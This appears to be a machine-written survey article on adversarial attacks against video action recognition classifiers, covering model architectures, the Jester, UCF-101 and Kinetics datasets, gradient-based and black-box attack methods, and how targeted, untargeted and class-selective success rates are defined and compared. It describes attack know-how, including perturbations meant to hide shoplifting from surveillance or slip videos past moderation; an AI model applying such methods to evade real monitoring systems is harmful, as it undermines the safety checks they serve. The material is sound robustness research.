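# Targeted and untargeted adversarial attacks on video action recognition models

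## Video classifiers and the small changes that mislead them

An adversarial attack on a video classifier is a small, deliberate change to a video that makes the classifier mislabel it, though a person watching would notice little or nothing. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. The classifier under attack is called the victim model. Research on these attacks began with still images and extended to video around 2018. Most experiments comparing targeted and untargeted attacks on video date from 2018 to 2022.

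Action recognition models assign a video to one of a fixed list of actions, such as bowling, drumming or sliding a hand to the left. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on these models, mentions content moderation and sports analytics among the models' uses. An attacker might want to get a video past a moderation system, or to stop a surveillance system from reporting the actions it records.

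### From frames to a label

A video action recognition model takes in a clip with a fixed number of frames, often 16 or 32, and computes a score for each class. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Most videos are longer than a clip, so researchers usually run the model on several clips from the same video and average the results.

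A single frame is often not enough to identify an action. Carreira and Zisserman (2017) point out in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* that a model that pools predictions from separate frames cannot, even in principle, tell opening a door from closing it. C3D, I3D, SlowFast and TPN, the four models that recur in the attack literature, account for time in different ways.

C3D uses 3D convolution to preserve the order of frames. A convolutional network slides small filters over its input and records how strongly each patch matches. A 2D filter covers only height and width. If it receives a stack of frames, it merges them into one flat output, so the order of events is lost after the first layer. A 3D filter also spans a few frames and slides along the time axis, so its output is still ordered in time. Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional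 Networks*, compared filters that spanned one, three, five and seven frames. Three worked best. One was clearly the worst, since it amounts to treating each frame separately. C3D therefore uses 3×3×3 filters in all eight of its convolution layers. It takes 16 frames as input, each cropped to 112 by 112 pixels.

Networks like C3D had many parameters and could not start from the weights of image classifiers, which were trained on much more data. Carreira and Zisserman addressed this with I3D, short for "inflated 3D". They took a successful image network and gave every 2D filter a time dimension, turning an N×N filter into an N×N×N one. To fill the new filter, they copied the old weights N times and divided them by N. This way, the new filter gives exactly the same response as the original on what they call a boring video, a single image repeated. If N is 3, for example, each of three identical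 frames contributes a third of the original response. The inflated network therefore starts with the features the image network learned, and learns motion by training on real video. It trained on 64 frames at a time, about two and a half seconds. On Kinetics, a large collection of YouTube clips, the colour version reached 71.1% accuracy, against 56.1% for a C3D-like network.

*SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a model with two pathways that process the same stretch of video at different frame rates. The design reflects the fact that an object's identity changes slowly while its movement can be quick, as when a hand waves but remains a hand. In the main example, which uses a 64-frame stretch, the slow pathway takes every 16th frame, four in all, and has most of the network's capacity. The fast pathway takes every second frame, 32 in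 all, but has only an eighth as many channels (parallel feature maps) and accounts for about a fifth of the computation. Connections at several depths carry features from the fast pathway into the slow one, and the classifier at the end uses both. An attacker can therefore affect the classification only by changing frames that at least one pathway samples.

The Temporal Pyramid Network (TPN) is designed to handle differences in the speed of actions. Walking, jogging and running can look alike in a still, and the same action takes an old man longer than a young one. SlowFast handles this by sampling the input at two rates, which requires two branches. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2020) observed in *Temporal Pyramid Network for Action Recognition* that a single network already captures several tempos, because each deeper layer draws on a longer stretch of time. TPN takes frames at a single rate,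 collects features from four depths of the network, resizes them to a common spatial size, shortens each in time by its own factor, and passes information between the levels before making a joint prediction. It is an add-on to another network, and it raised the accuracy of a 3D ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, by 2 percentage points on Kinetics-400.

A model's name does not always identify its architecture. The "I3D" in Yang and colleagues' experiments is the slow pathway of SlowFast on its own, an inflated ResNet, whereas Carreira and Zisserman inflated a different image network, Inception-v1. Two papers may therefore report attacks on different networks under the name "I3D". Models with different names, such as a TPN and a SlowFast model, can also share much of their architecture.

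### Optical flow and the word "two-stream"

An older design has a separate input for motion. In *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) trained one network on single colour frames and another on optical flow, then combined their class scores. Optical flow records how far and in which direction each point in a frame moves by the next frame. The horizontal and vertical parts of this movement form two images per pair of frames, and the second network takes a stack of these images from consecutive pairs.

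SlowFast also has two branches, but both take colour frames, and the model computes no optical flow. Feichtenhofer and colleagues note this difference and describe their model as a single-stream architecture that operates at two frame rates. Others use "two-stream" more loosely. The survey *SMART-Vision* (2025) applies it to systems that learn about space and time through separate paths, and *Video action recognition for lane-change classification and prediction of surrounding vehicles* (2021) classes SlowFast as two-stream while noting that it does not use flow. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label alone what a victim model takes as input.

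Carreira and Zisserman trained one I3D network on colour frames and another on optical flow, then averaged their predictions, which raised accuracy on Kinetics from 71.1% for colour alone to 74.2%. *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (2018) explains that traditional flow algorithms are not differentiable, so an attacker cannot follow a gradient from the class score back through the flow to the pixels, and this blocks the usual white-box attacks on the frames. Most attacks on I3D target the colour stream. *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (Li, Aich and colleagues, 2021), which attacks all four models, describes its I3D victim by its inflated filters and mentions no flow stream.

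### The datasets

Three collections of labelled video supply most of the test material. One is Jester, a collection of hand gestures. *The Jester Dataset*, by Materzynska, Berger and colleagues, described it in 2019. For the dataset, 1,376 crowd workers filmed themselves in front of their own computers, producing 148,092 three-second clips at 12 frames per second. Of the 27 classes, 25 are gestures, including near-opposites such as zooming in and zooming out with two fingers. The other two are "No gesture", in which a person keeps still, and "Doing other things", which covers actions such as yawning and stretching. Materzynska and colleagues count only five gestures, including thumb up and stop sign, that a single frame could identify. The rest depend on movement or fine visual detail. Qualcomm now hosts the collection on its *jester dataset* page.

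UCF-101 has 13,320 YouTube videos of 101 everyday actions, such as applying lipstick or cutting in the kitchen. The setting in these videos reveals a lot about the action, and Simonyan and Zisserman found that a network given only still frames did fairly well. Kinetics-400, the largest of the three, has at least 400 clips for each of 400 actions (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, 2017). Each clip lasts about ten seconds and comes from a different YouTube video.

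Before attacking the four models, Li and colleagues measured their accuracy on unaltered 16-frame clips. On Jester, accuracy ranged only from 89.5% for SlowFast to 91.2% for I3D, but on UCF-101 it ranged from 71.7% for I3D to 85.4% for SlowFast. The original I3D trained on 64 frames, however, and SlowFast's main example also spans 64. Sixteen consecutive Jester frames cover about 1.3 seconds, less than half of a recording.

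These models are no longer state of the art. VCR-Bench still includes all four among its 30 classifiers, alongside newer ones built on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. TPN correctly classified 63.1% of the benchmark's sample of Kinetics-400 videos, and the transformer-based UniFormerV2 86.7%.

### A classifier on a live stream

Dataset clips are already cut to one action each, but a camera produces a continuous stream, so the system must locate a gesture before classifying it. *Dynamic LIBRAS Gesture Recognition via CNN over Spatiotemporal Matrix Representation* (2026), on Brazilian sign language, explains that cutting the stream into fixed blocks works badly because a gesture may begin in one block and end in the next, and the system then misses it. The usual remedy is a sliding window that advances by one or a few frames at a time, so that successive clips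 overlap.

Qin and Timotijevic (2026), in *Online Hand Gesture Recognition Using 3D Convolutional Neural Networks*, built a two-stage gesture recognition system with models they trained on Jester. The work dates back to a master's dissertation from autumn 2020. A small network with under a million parameters detects whether a gesture is under way from windows of eight frames, using four successive windows for each decision. If it detects a gesture, the system runs a larger classifier, either C3D or ResNeXt-101, which takes 16 or 32 frames and outputs a probability for each gesture. The system can accept an answer before the gesture ends if the most probable class is far enough ahead of the second.

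The ResNeXt-101 classifier with 16 frames correctly identified 89.5% of pre-cut Jester clips but did much worse on a continuous stream. Qin and Timotijevic recorded 20 test videos with four gestures in each and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the system's list of gestures into the true one. The best version scored 37.5%, equivalent to 50 corrections for 80 gestures, and took about three seconds to respond. With 32 frames, the same classifier's accuracy rose to 92.0% on pre-cut clips, but its score on the stream fell to 25%. The test is small, but the gap is a reason to treat attack results with care too, since nearly all of them come from pre-cut clips.

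Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, describe what an attacker must do to fool a live system. They assume the attacker can alter the video on its way to the classifier, by intercepting the stream or by installing malware beforehand. The classifier scores every class in every window, and the system identifies the current action from the curves these scores form over time. To hide an action, the attacker has to keep its score low in each window without knowing where the windows begin.

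### Perturbation, budget and gradient step

An adversarial perturbation is the set of changes that the attacker adds to a clip. If *x* is the original clip and *δ* the perturbation, the victim model receives *x* + *δ*. The perturbation budget limits how much each pixel value can change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and Li and colleagues (2021) allowed a change of 10 in either direction, about 4% of the range. Plinskiy and colleagues use 8, which they describe as a standard value. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025), an attack on large general-purpose video models, also uses 8.

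An attacker who can change each input value only slightly can still mislead a video classifier, because a clip has so many values. A clip of 16 frames at 112 by 112 pixels in three colour channels has 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 values, compared with 37,632 for one frame. The network computes weighted sums of its inputs, so a few hundred thousand small changes in well-chosen directions can add up to a large change in its scores.

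The gradient supplies the directions. The attacker writes down a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal (the exact loss depends on whether the attack is targeted), and asks for each pixel value whether raising it slightly would raise or lower that number. Then every value moves one small step the helpful way, and the calculation starts again from the altered clip. In the form that Li and colleagues (2021) use, after an image attack called the Basic Iterative Method, one step is:

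*x*ᵢ = clip( *x*ᵢ₋₁ − *h* · sign(*g*ᵢ) ),  with *x*₀ = *x*

Here *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the loss at step *i*, and *h* is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient value, and the clip function pulls back any value that differs from the original by more than the budget allows. The update has a minus sign because the attacker wants to lower the loss. Many papers instead write the attack as raising the model's ordinary classification error, which makes the sign a plus.

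The Fast Gradient Sign Method takes a single large step of this kind. Repeating smaller steps gives a stronger attack on the model that supplied the gradient, and this approach is still in use. For most of its tasks, *From Pretrain to Pain* uses a variant that carries momentum over from earlier steps, with 20 steps of 1/255 and a budget of 8/255. Eight steps in the same direction use up the budget for a pixel value, and the remaining twelve allow the direction to change.

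### What the attacker knows about the model

Everything above requires a gradient, and whether the attacker can compute one depends on their access to the model. In a white-box setting, the attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can calculate the exact gradient for all 602,112 values in a single backward pass. In a black-box setting, the attacker can only submit videos and see the model's outputs, and each submission counts as one query. Changing the values one at a time would take more than 600,000 queries for a single gradient step, so practical black-box attacks estimate the gradient from far fewer.

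A transfer attack does not query the victim model. The attacker computes the perturbation on a model they have full access to and applies it to the victim, hoping that both models respond to similar features. The two can be different kinds of model. In *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed perturbations using only image classifiers. They altered each frame to move the classifier's internal features as far as possible from those of the original frame, then reassembled the frames and gave the result to video models including SlowFast and TPN. These untargeted attacks succeeded on average 77.9% of the time on Kinetics-400 and 65.7% on UCF-101.

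## What counts as success: any wrong label, a chosen label, or one missed class

Wei and colleagues reported a 77.9% success rate for untargeted attacks on Kinetics-400, counting every attacked video that received a wrong label, whichever label it was. If they had used a targeted goal, which requires a particular wrong label for each video, the same altered videos could not have scored higher and would probably have scored much lower. A success rate therefore means little without knowing the attacker's goal. Attackers have also pursued a third goal, making a video classifier miss one class while it still recognises the rest.

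### The three goals

Let *f*(*x*) be the label that the victim model gives to a video *x*, let *y* be the correct label, and let *x*′ be the altered video, which must stay within the perturbation budget. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, define the first two goals as follows:

- An untargeted attack succeeds if *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*.
- A targeted attack succeeds if *f*(*x*′) = *t*, where *t* is a wrong label (*t* ≠ *y*) that the attacker chose in advance.

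In one paper's opening example, the model labels a video "writing on board", and after a targeted attack it labels the same video "bowling". If the new label had been "drumming", the attack would have met only the untargeted goal.

The class-selective goal concerns many videos at once. Li and colleagues (2018) consider an attacker who wants a surveillance system in a shop to miss shoplifting. The attacker does not know when the theft will appear on camera, so the perturbation has to run all the time, over every customer. If it disturbed every class, the system might start reporting harmless actions as shoplifting and raise the alarm. Li and colleagues therefore look for a perturbation *p* that meets two conditions, where *c* is the class to hide:

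- *f*(*x* + *p*) ≠ *c* for clips that show *c*
- *f*(*x* + *p*) = *y* for clips that show anything else

They report a success rate for each condition: the share of clips from the hidden class that the model gets wrong, and the share of other clips that it still gets right. Neither rate means much alone. Their Jester classifier was about 90% accurate without an attack, so a perturbation of zero would score about 10% on the first rate and 90% on the second. A perturbation that made the model misclassify every clip would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

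### Why every targeted success is also an untargeted one

Any altered video that meets the targeted goal also meets the untargeted goal, because if *f*(*x*′) = *t* and *t* is a wrong label, then *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*. The reverse does not hold, because the model may give a wrong label other than *t*.

Jester has 27 classes, so each video has 26 possible target labels. An untargeted attack on a video can succeed exactly when at least one of the 26 targeted attacks can. If both attacks search perfectly, on the same videos and under the same limits, the untargeted success rate is therefore at least as high as the targeted one, however the attacker picks the target labels. The two rates are equal if the attacker picks an achievable target for every video that has one.

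Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones, while Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, say that an untargeted attack is in theory "strictly easier". The two descriptions are compatible, because an untargeted attacker has a less demanding goal and so should succeed more often.

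### The losses, with a worked example

The loss that an attack lowers depends on its goal. For targeted attacks, Li and colleagues (2021) use the cross-entropy on the target label:

*L* = −log *p*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the model gives to the target label. The loss is large when *p*ₜ is close to zero and falls to zero as *p*ₜ approaches one.

For untargeted attacks they use a margin loss on the two highest probabilities. Let *p*ᵧ be the probability of the correct label and *p*ᵣ that of its strongest rival, whichever label that is at the moment. Then:

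*K* = *p*ᵧ − *p*ᵣ + *m*,  *L* = max(0, min(*K*²/*m*, *K*))

The constant *m* is the margin by which the rival should end up ahead. While the correct label leads, *K* is larger than *m* and the loss equals *K*, so the loss falls linearly as the lead shrinks. Once the rival overtakes, the loss follows the quadratic term and flattens out, reaching zero when the rival leads by *m*.

The table below shows invented probabilities for a Jester video of someone sliding a hand to the right. The attacker's target label is "thumb up".

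| Label | Original | Altered version A | Altered version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding hand right (correct) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Sliding two fingers right | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Thumb up (target) | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Stop sign | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| The other 23 classes together | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The model labels version A "sliding two fingers right", which is an untargeted success but a targeted failure. Version B meets both goals. With a margin of 0.05, the untargeted loss is 0.57 for the original and zero for both altered versions, so an untargeted search could stop at version A. The targeted loss, using natural logarithms, falls from 3.22 for the original to 1.51 for version A and 0.78 for version B.

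The attacker has to check the predicted label as well as the targeted loss, because the loss alone does not determine whether the attack has succeeded. A target probability of 0.45 is too low if the correct label still has 0.50, but 0.30 is enough if every other label is below that.

Neither altered version could show a class-selective success. If the attacker wants to hide "sliding hand right", both meet the first condition on this video. The second condition depends on what the same perturbation does to videos of the other 26 classes. The loss that Li and colleagues (2018) use therefore has two sums:

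*L* = λ · Σ −log(1 − *p*ᵧ) + Σ −log *p*ᵧ

The first sum runs over clips of the class to hide and falls as the model loses confidence in their correct label. The second runs over all other clips and falls as the model gains confidence in their correct labels. A smaller weight λ protects the other classes better but hides the chosen class less reliably.

Li and colleagues (2021) also tested two other untargeted losses: a margin loss without the extra *m*, and −log(1 − *p*ᵧ), which lowers the probability of the correct label without favouring any particular wrong label. For untargeted attacks, Jiang and colleagues reverse the sign of the model's ordinary classification loss.

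The choice of loss can greatly affect how often a targeted attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on a classifier of handwritten digits. One measured how far the target label's probability fell below the highest probability of any other label, and attacks using it succeeded in 44% of attempts with random target labels. Computing the same difference from the scores before the softmax raised the success rate to 100%. A low success rate can therefore reflect a poor loss, even when the model is easy to fool.

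### How real searches break the order

Published success rates are sometimes higher for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones, even though every targeted success also counts as an untargeted success. With a budget of 10, Li and colleagues (2021) fooled TPN on 92.6% of Jester videos in targeted attacks and 92.4% in untargeted ones. That gap is negligible because they used only 108 videos, four from each class, so one video changes the rate by almost a percentage point. The gap is too large to dismiss on UCF-101, where their attack on C3D with a budget of 16 succeeded on 98.0% of videos when targeted and 86.2% when untargeted.

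Each of those targeted successes also meets the untargeted criterion, because the video gets a wrong label with a perturbation within the budget. If both runs used the same videos, at least 98% of them had an untargeted solution, and the untargeted search missed some. The effect of the budget also suggests this, as raising it from 10 to 16 lifted the targeted rate from 85.8% to 98.0% but left the untargeted rate at 86.2%. The lower untargeted rate reflects the search more than C3D's robustness.

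One likely cause is that the targeted attacks could use more than three times as many queries. Another is that the losses differ. Carlini and colleagues explain that many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the correct label while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another, and that these are not exact opposites. A targeted search keeps pushing towards one label, while an untargeted search with a margin loss pushes towards whichever wrong label currently scores highest, even if that label cannot overtake the correct one within the budget.

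Untargeted and targeted searches can also start from different videos. Jiang and colleagues start an untargeted attack from the original video. They start a targeted attack from a different video that already has the target label, then move it toward the original in small steps while keeping that label. Their attacker sees only the top label and its probability, so it can read the target label's score only while that label ranks first. The two searches explore different altered videos, so one can find a solution that the other misses.

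For these reasons, Carlini and colleagues recommend running both kinds of attack when testing a defence, and saying which is which. They note that trying each wrong label in turn sometimes works better than one untargeted attack. Carlini and Wagner treat the untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for trying every target label and keeping the result closest to the original input.

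### Random, easiest and hardest target labels

A targeted success rate also depends on how the attacker chose the labels. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases. In the average case, the attacker draws the target label at random from the wrong ones. In the best case, the attacker tries every wrong label and reports the result for the easiest, and in the worst case, the result for the hardest. An attacker who can't try every label can use the model's second choice on the unaltered video as a guess at the easiest.

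In their tests on handwritten digits, the choice of target label made a large difference for a weak attack, the single-step Fast Gradient Sign Method. It succeeded on 100% of images with the easiest target label, 42% with a random one and 0% with the hardest. The version that takes repeated small steps succeeded on every image in all three cases.

Those experiments had no fixed perturbation budget, however, and harder labels required larger changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the largest change the repeated-step attack made to any pixel value averaged about 2 out of 255 for the easiest label, 3.6 for a random one and 5.9 for the hardest. With a budget of 4, the same attack would look very effective for the easiest labels and much less effective for the hardest.

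Li and colleagues (2021) draw a random target label for each video. On Jester, each video has 26 possible wrong labels, so only about four of their 108 videos would receive the nearest one by chance. Their targeted results therefore describe the average case, and an attacker free to pick an easy label should do better.

Drawing target labels at random also adds noise to the results. Li and colleagues (2021) ran targeted attacks on I3D five times, using Jester videos, a perturbation budget of 16, and new random labels and search directions for each run. Their own attack, GEO-TRAP, succeeded on every video in all five runs, but the average number of queries ranged from 5,758 to 11,782. The success rate of an older attack that alters only selected frames and regions ranged from 74.0% to 81.5%. Because the labels and search directions changed together, the experiment cannot separate the effect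 of the labels.

### Borderline cases

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model labels "sliding hand right" as any other gesture, so "sliding two fingers right" counts as much as "thumb up" or "stop sign". In practice, confusing the two sliding gestures may have no effect. If an application turns the page for either one, the user will not notice the error. Li and colleagues (2018) point out that the two gestures involve similar movement, which may make this error easier to cause than most. A wrong label that is close to the true one can still suit an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion. Li and colleagues give the example of a baseball game in which the model labels a hit as applying make-up, which a human supervisor would probably question.

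A target label close to the correct one raises the same problem for targeted attacks. If the attacker chose "sliding two fingers right" in advance, version A in the table becomes a targeted success, although the video is unchanged. Comparing that result with one for a distant label would be misleading. If only certain mistakes do harm, an evaluation can specify them. In malware detection, an example from Carlini and colleagues, the defender may care about malicious programs classified as harmless but not about the reverse.

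A targeted attack can also cause a wrong label other than the chosen one. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017), on image classifiers, calls this outcome "semi-successful" and does not count it as a targeted success. It still counts as an untargeted success, so researchers who record these cases can add them to the targeted successes to get a minimum untargeted success rate without running another attack.

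If the model already mislabels the original video, the condition for untargeted success, *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*, is met before the attack begins. In experiments by Li and colleagues (2021), the I3D model misclassified 28.3% of unaltered UCF-101 clips, so an untargeted attack that changed nothing would have a 28.3% success rate if those clips counted. A targeted attack would benefit only when the mistaken label happened to be the target. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking only videos that the model classifies correctly. Carlini and colleagues note that this requirement is common, but that some papers accept any label different from the model's original one. Under that rule, an attack that accidentally corrected a mistake would count as a success.

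Videos longer than a clip raise another question: whether *f*(*x*) is the label of one clip or of the whole video. Plinskiy and colleagues combine the predictions for several clips into one label per video. If they do this by averaging probabilities, an attack can fool every clip and still fail. Take a video with two clips and three possible labels:

| | Correct label | Wrong label A | Wrong label B |
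|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Clip 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.325 | 0.30 |

The model gives each clip a different wrong label, but the correct label still has the highest average score, so the attack fails. It would have worked if it had pushed both clips towards the same wrong label. On a live stream, where the system smooths scores over successive windows, a wrong label in one window may also have no effect. Li and colleagues (2018) designed their attack for live streams, but they measured its success rate on individual clips.

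### Two meanings of "target class"

In the class-selective literature, "target class" means the true class that the attacker wants to hide. When Li and colleagues (2018) give "sliding hand right" as a target class, the videos show a hand sliding right, and the attack succeeds if the model outputs any other label. In a targeted attack, "target class" usually means the label that the attacker wants the model to produce, and the 2021 paper uses it this way even though Shasha Li is the first author of both. The 2018 abstract reports misclassification rates of over 80% for "targeted activities", but this is an untargeted result on one class and is not comparable with the targeted success rates from 2021.

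"Target" has other uses. Jiang and colleagues call the victim model the "target model". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "targeted poisoning" for attacks that tamper with training data so that the model fails on a few selected samples. The targets in this case are those samples, and the term alone does not mean that the attacker chose a particular wrong label.

In a current benchmark, Plinskiy and colleagues describe the attacks behind their main results as "adaptive targeted attacks", but their success rates are best read as untargeted. For TPN, they report 63.12% accuracy on unaltered videos, a 59.63% attack success rate and 25.48% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy equals 63.12% × (1 − 0.5963), which is what remains if every wrong label counts as a success. The same calculation reproduces the robust accuracy of all 19 models in their results, give or take rounding. If they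 had counted only hits on a chosen label, some failed attacks would presumably have produced other wrong labels, and robust accuracy would have been lower than the calculation gives.

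## How a success rate is computed

Plinskiy and colleagues compute the success rate by dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of videos the model classified correctly before the attack. The calculation that reproduces their robust accuracies depends on this denominator. With a different denominator, query limit or way of sampling frames, the same attack on the same model would produce a different success rate.

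### Which videos count

Let *A* be the model's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test videos it classifies correctly, and let *S* be the untargeted success rate on those videos. The attack leaves a share 1 − *S* of them correct, so:

robust accuracy = *A* × (1 − *S*)

The formula assumes that videos the model already mislabels stay wrong, although an altered version could happen to receive the correct label.

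It does not work for targeted success rates. Suppose a model correctly classifies 80 of the 100 videos in a test set. The table gives invented results for attacks on those 80.

| | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Still the correct label | 20 | 28 |
| The target label | no target | 40 |
| Another wrong label | 60 | 12 |
| Success rate | 75% | 50% |
| *A* × (1 − success rate) | 20% | 40% |
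| Actual robust accuracy | 20% | 28% |

For the targeted attack, the formula counts as correct the 12 videos that the model misclassified as something other than the target class. The resulting 40% is therefore only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

The denominator can also depend on the attack's goal. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a study of image classifiers, divides untargeted successes by the number of correctly classified images but targeted successes by the total number of images. Under that rule, the targeted attack in the table would have a success rate of 40% if it never reached the target label on the 20 remaining videos, and 52% if it reached it on 12 of them.

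A model with a lower attack success rate is not always more accurate under attack. In *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos*, Wei, Wang and Yan (2023) reran the "heuristic attack" from *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which alters only selected frames and regions. In untargeted attacks on Kinetics-400, it fooled C3D on 48% of videos and SlowFast on 54%, which makes C3D look more robust. But C3D's clean accuracy was 54.2%, against 74.4% for SlowFast. If the success rates held for every video that each model gets right, C3D would classify 28% of all videos correctly under attack and SlowFast 34%.

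### Query limits and average cost

A black-box attack stops when it reaches its query limit, so a higher limit can raise the success rate. For untargeted attacks, Wei, Wang and Yan allowed 15,000 queries per video, while Jiang and colleagues allowed 300,000.

Query and perturbation limits may also differ between untargeted and targeted attacks. *Motion-Excited Sampler* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) allowed 60,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 3% of the pixel range (about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale) for untargeted attacks, but 200,000 queries and 5% (about 13) for targeted ones. Because the targeted attacks had looser limits, comparing the two success rates would understate how much harder the targeted goal is.

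Papers usually report an average number of queries alongside the success rate. Zhang and colleagues count each failed attack as having used the whole limit, *Q*. If *q* is the mean cost of a successful attack and *S* is now the success rate for either goal, then:

average number of queries = *S* × *q* + (1 − *S*) × *Q*

When many attacks fail, the query limit largely determines this average. Li and colleagues (2021) also include failures. With a limit of 200,000, their targeted attack on TPN succeeded on 40.0% of UCF-101 videos and averaged 141,629 queries. If every failure used the full limit, failures accounted for 0.6 × 200,000 = 120,000 of that average, and successful attacks averaged about 54,000 queries.

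Jiang and colleagues leave failures out of the average query count, which can make a less successful attack appear to need fewer queries. In their targeted tests on UCF-101, against a model that combines a convolutional network with a recurrent one, the SR-BAD attack averaged 147,322 queries and succeeded on 45.5% of videos, while P-BAD averaged 159,723 queries and succeeded on 60.4%. If each failure counts as 300,000 queries, P-BAD needs fewer queries on average, about 215,000 compared with 231,000 for SR-BAD.

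An average query count that includes failures can still be misleading if an attack gives up before the query limit. In Li and colleagues' untargeted tests on C3D with UCF-101, the heuristic attack averaged 5,206 queries and their own attack, GEO-TRAP, averaged 11,490. But the heuristic attack failed on 29.8% of videos. If each failure had run to the limit of 60,000 queries, the failures alone would have added 17,880 to the average, so they must have stopped much earlier. With failures counted at the full limit, the heuristic attack would have had the higher average.

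### Clips, frames and the label of a video

Clip length affects a model's accuracy before the attack, and therefore which videos researchers attack. Jiang and colleagues gave I3D 64 frames from each Kinetics-400 video and 32 from each UCF-101 video. Its accuracy on Kinetics-400 was 64.7%, lower than Carreira and Zisserman's 71.1%, and they attribute most of the gap to using fewer frames at test time. On UCF-101, their I3D reached 91.3%, while Li and colleagues' I3D reached 71.7% on 16-frame clips. The two networks also differed in other ways, but if only correctly classified videos were attacked, the set of videos would be quite different for each model.

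The success rate also depends on which frames are attacked, because a classifier that later samples different frames may receive little or none of the perturbation. Wei and colleagues (2019) took 16 frames spread evenly over each video. In a ten-second video at 25 frames per second, such frames are about 0.6 seconds apart, whereas 16 consecutive frames cover only 0.64 seconds. Either way, the attack alters 16 of the 250 frames. Plinskiy and colleagues use a fixed sampling rule so that anyone who repeats a test gets the same frames.

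For longer videos, researchers also have to decide when an attack on several clips counts as a success. Suppose a video has three clips and an untargeted attack fools each one with a probability of 60%, independently of the others. The success rate then depends on the rule:

- If one fooled clip is enough, it is 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%.
- If the attack must fool at least two clips, it is 64.8%.
- If the attack must fool all three, it is 0.6³ = 21.6%.

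Real clips from the same video are not independent, so the differences would usually be smaller. Averaging the clips' probabilities, as in the earlier two-clip example, doesn't exactly match any of these rules, because one clip classified with high confidence can outweigh two uncertain ones.

### A fixed budget or the smallest change

So far, success has meant reaching the goal within a fixed perturbation budget. An attack can instead search until the label changes and then try to shrink the perturbation. Nearly all such attacks eventually succeed, so the useful result is the size of the perturbation they needed. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticises using the two designs side by side, because a success rate at one budget cannot be compared directly with a median perturbation size.

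The two are related, however. Suppose the smallest successful change to any pixel value, measured as the largest change in each video, is as follows for five videos on each of two models:

| | Smallest change needed | Median | Success rate with a budget of 5 | Success rate with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3, 5, 8, 12, 20 | 8 | 40% | 60% |
| Model B | 7, 7, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | 0% | 100% |

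The models have the same median, but model B is more robust at a budget of 5 and less robust at a budget of 10. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* found a similar reversal between two classifiers of small photographs, both trained to resist attacks. One was more accurate under attack at a budget of about 13 out of 255, but the other was more accurate at about 38.

That study therefore recommends plotting accuracy or success rate against the budget. For an attack that minimizes the perturbation, researchers can count how many perturbations fit within each budget. For an attack with a fixed budget, they can search for the smallest budget at which it succeeds on each input. The study also plots results against the number of queries or steps, because a model that fails after 100 steps resists an attack better than one that fails after 10, even if both reach zero accuracy.

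Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the budget until the attack reaches 100% success. If it never does, the attack probably has a fault. For attacks without a limit on the perturbation, they advise reporting its size instead of the success rate.

Video papers often report the mean absolute perturbation, which is the average change over all pixel values in the clip. The perturbation budget, by contrast, limits the largest change. If an attack changes every value in two of 16 frames by 10 and leaves the other frames unchanged, the largest change is 10 but the mean is only 1.25. Some papers therefore also report the mean over the altered frames and regions, which is 10 in this example. Readers can't convert a mean into a success rate at a given budget without the individual perturbations.

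### How much more a chosen label needed

The heuristic attack searches for a small change. Like Jiang and colleagues' targeted attack, it starts with a second video that already has the target label, or any wrong label if the attack is untargeted. It then looks along the line between the two videos for the point where the label changes, and adjusts the line's direction to bring that point closer to the original video. To alter fewer values, it drops frames that the wrong label does not depend on and concentrates on the foreground of the rest. The attacker sees only the top label and its probability.

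A 100% success rate is not very informative here, because the search starts from a video that already has a suitable label. Wei and colleagues (2019) report 100% for both targeted and untargeted attacks on both of their victim models, and the two kinds of attack differ only in the number of queries and the size of the perturbations. The victim models were C3D and LRCN, which extracts features from each frame with a 2D convolutional network and passes them to a recurrent network that processes them in order. The tests used UCF-101 and HMDB-51, a collection of about 7,000 clips of 51 human actions.

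| Model and dataset | Median queries, untargeted | Median queries, targeted | Mean perturbation, untargeted | Mean perturbation, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 12,940 | 167,217 | 3.0 | 10.9 |
| LRCN, UCF-101 | 8,422 | 399,655 | 1.8 | 11.2 |
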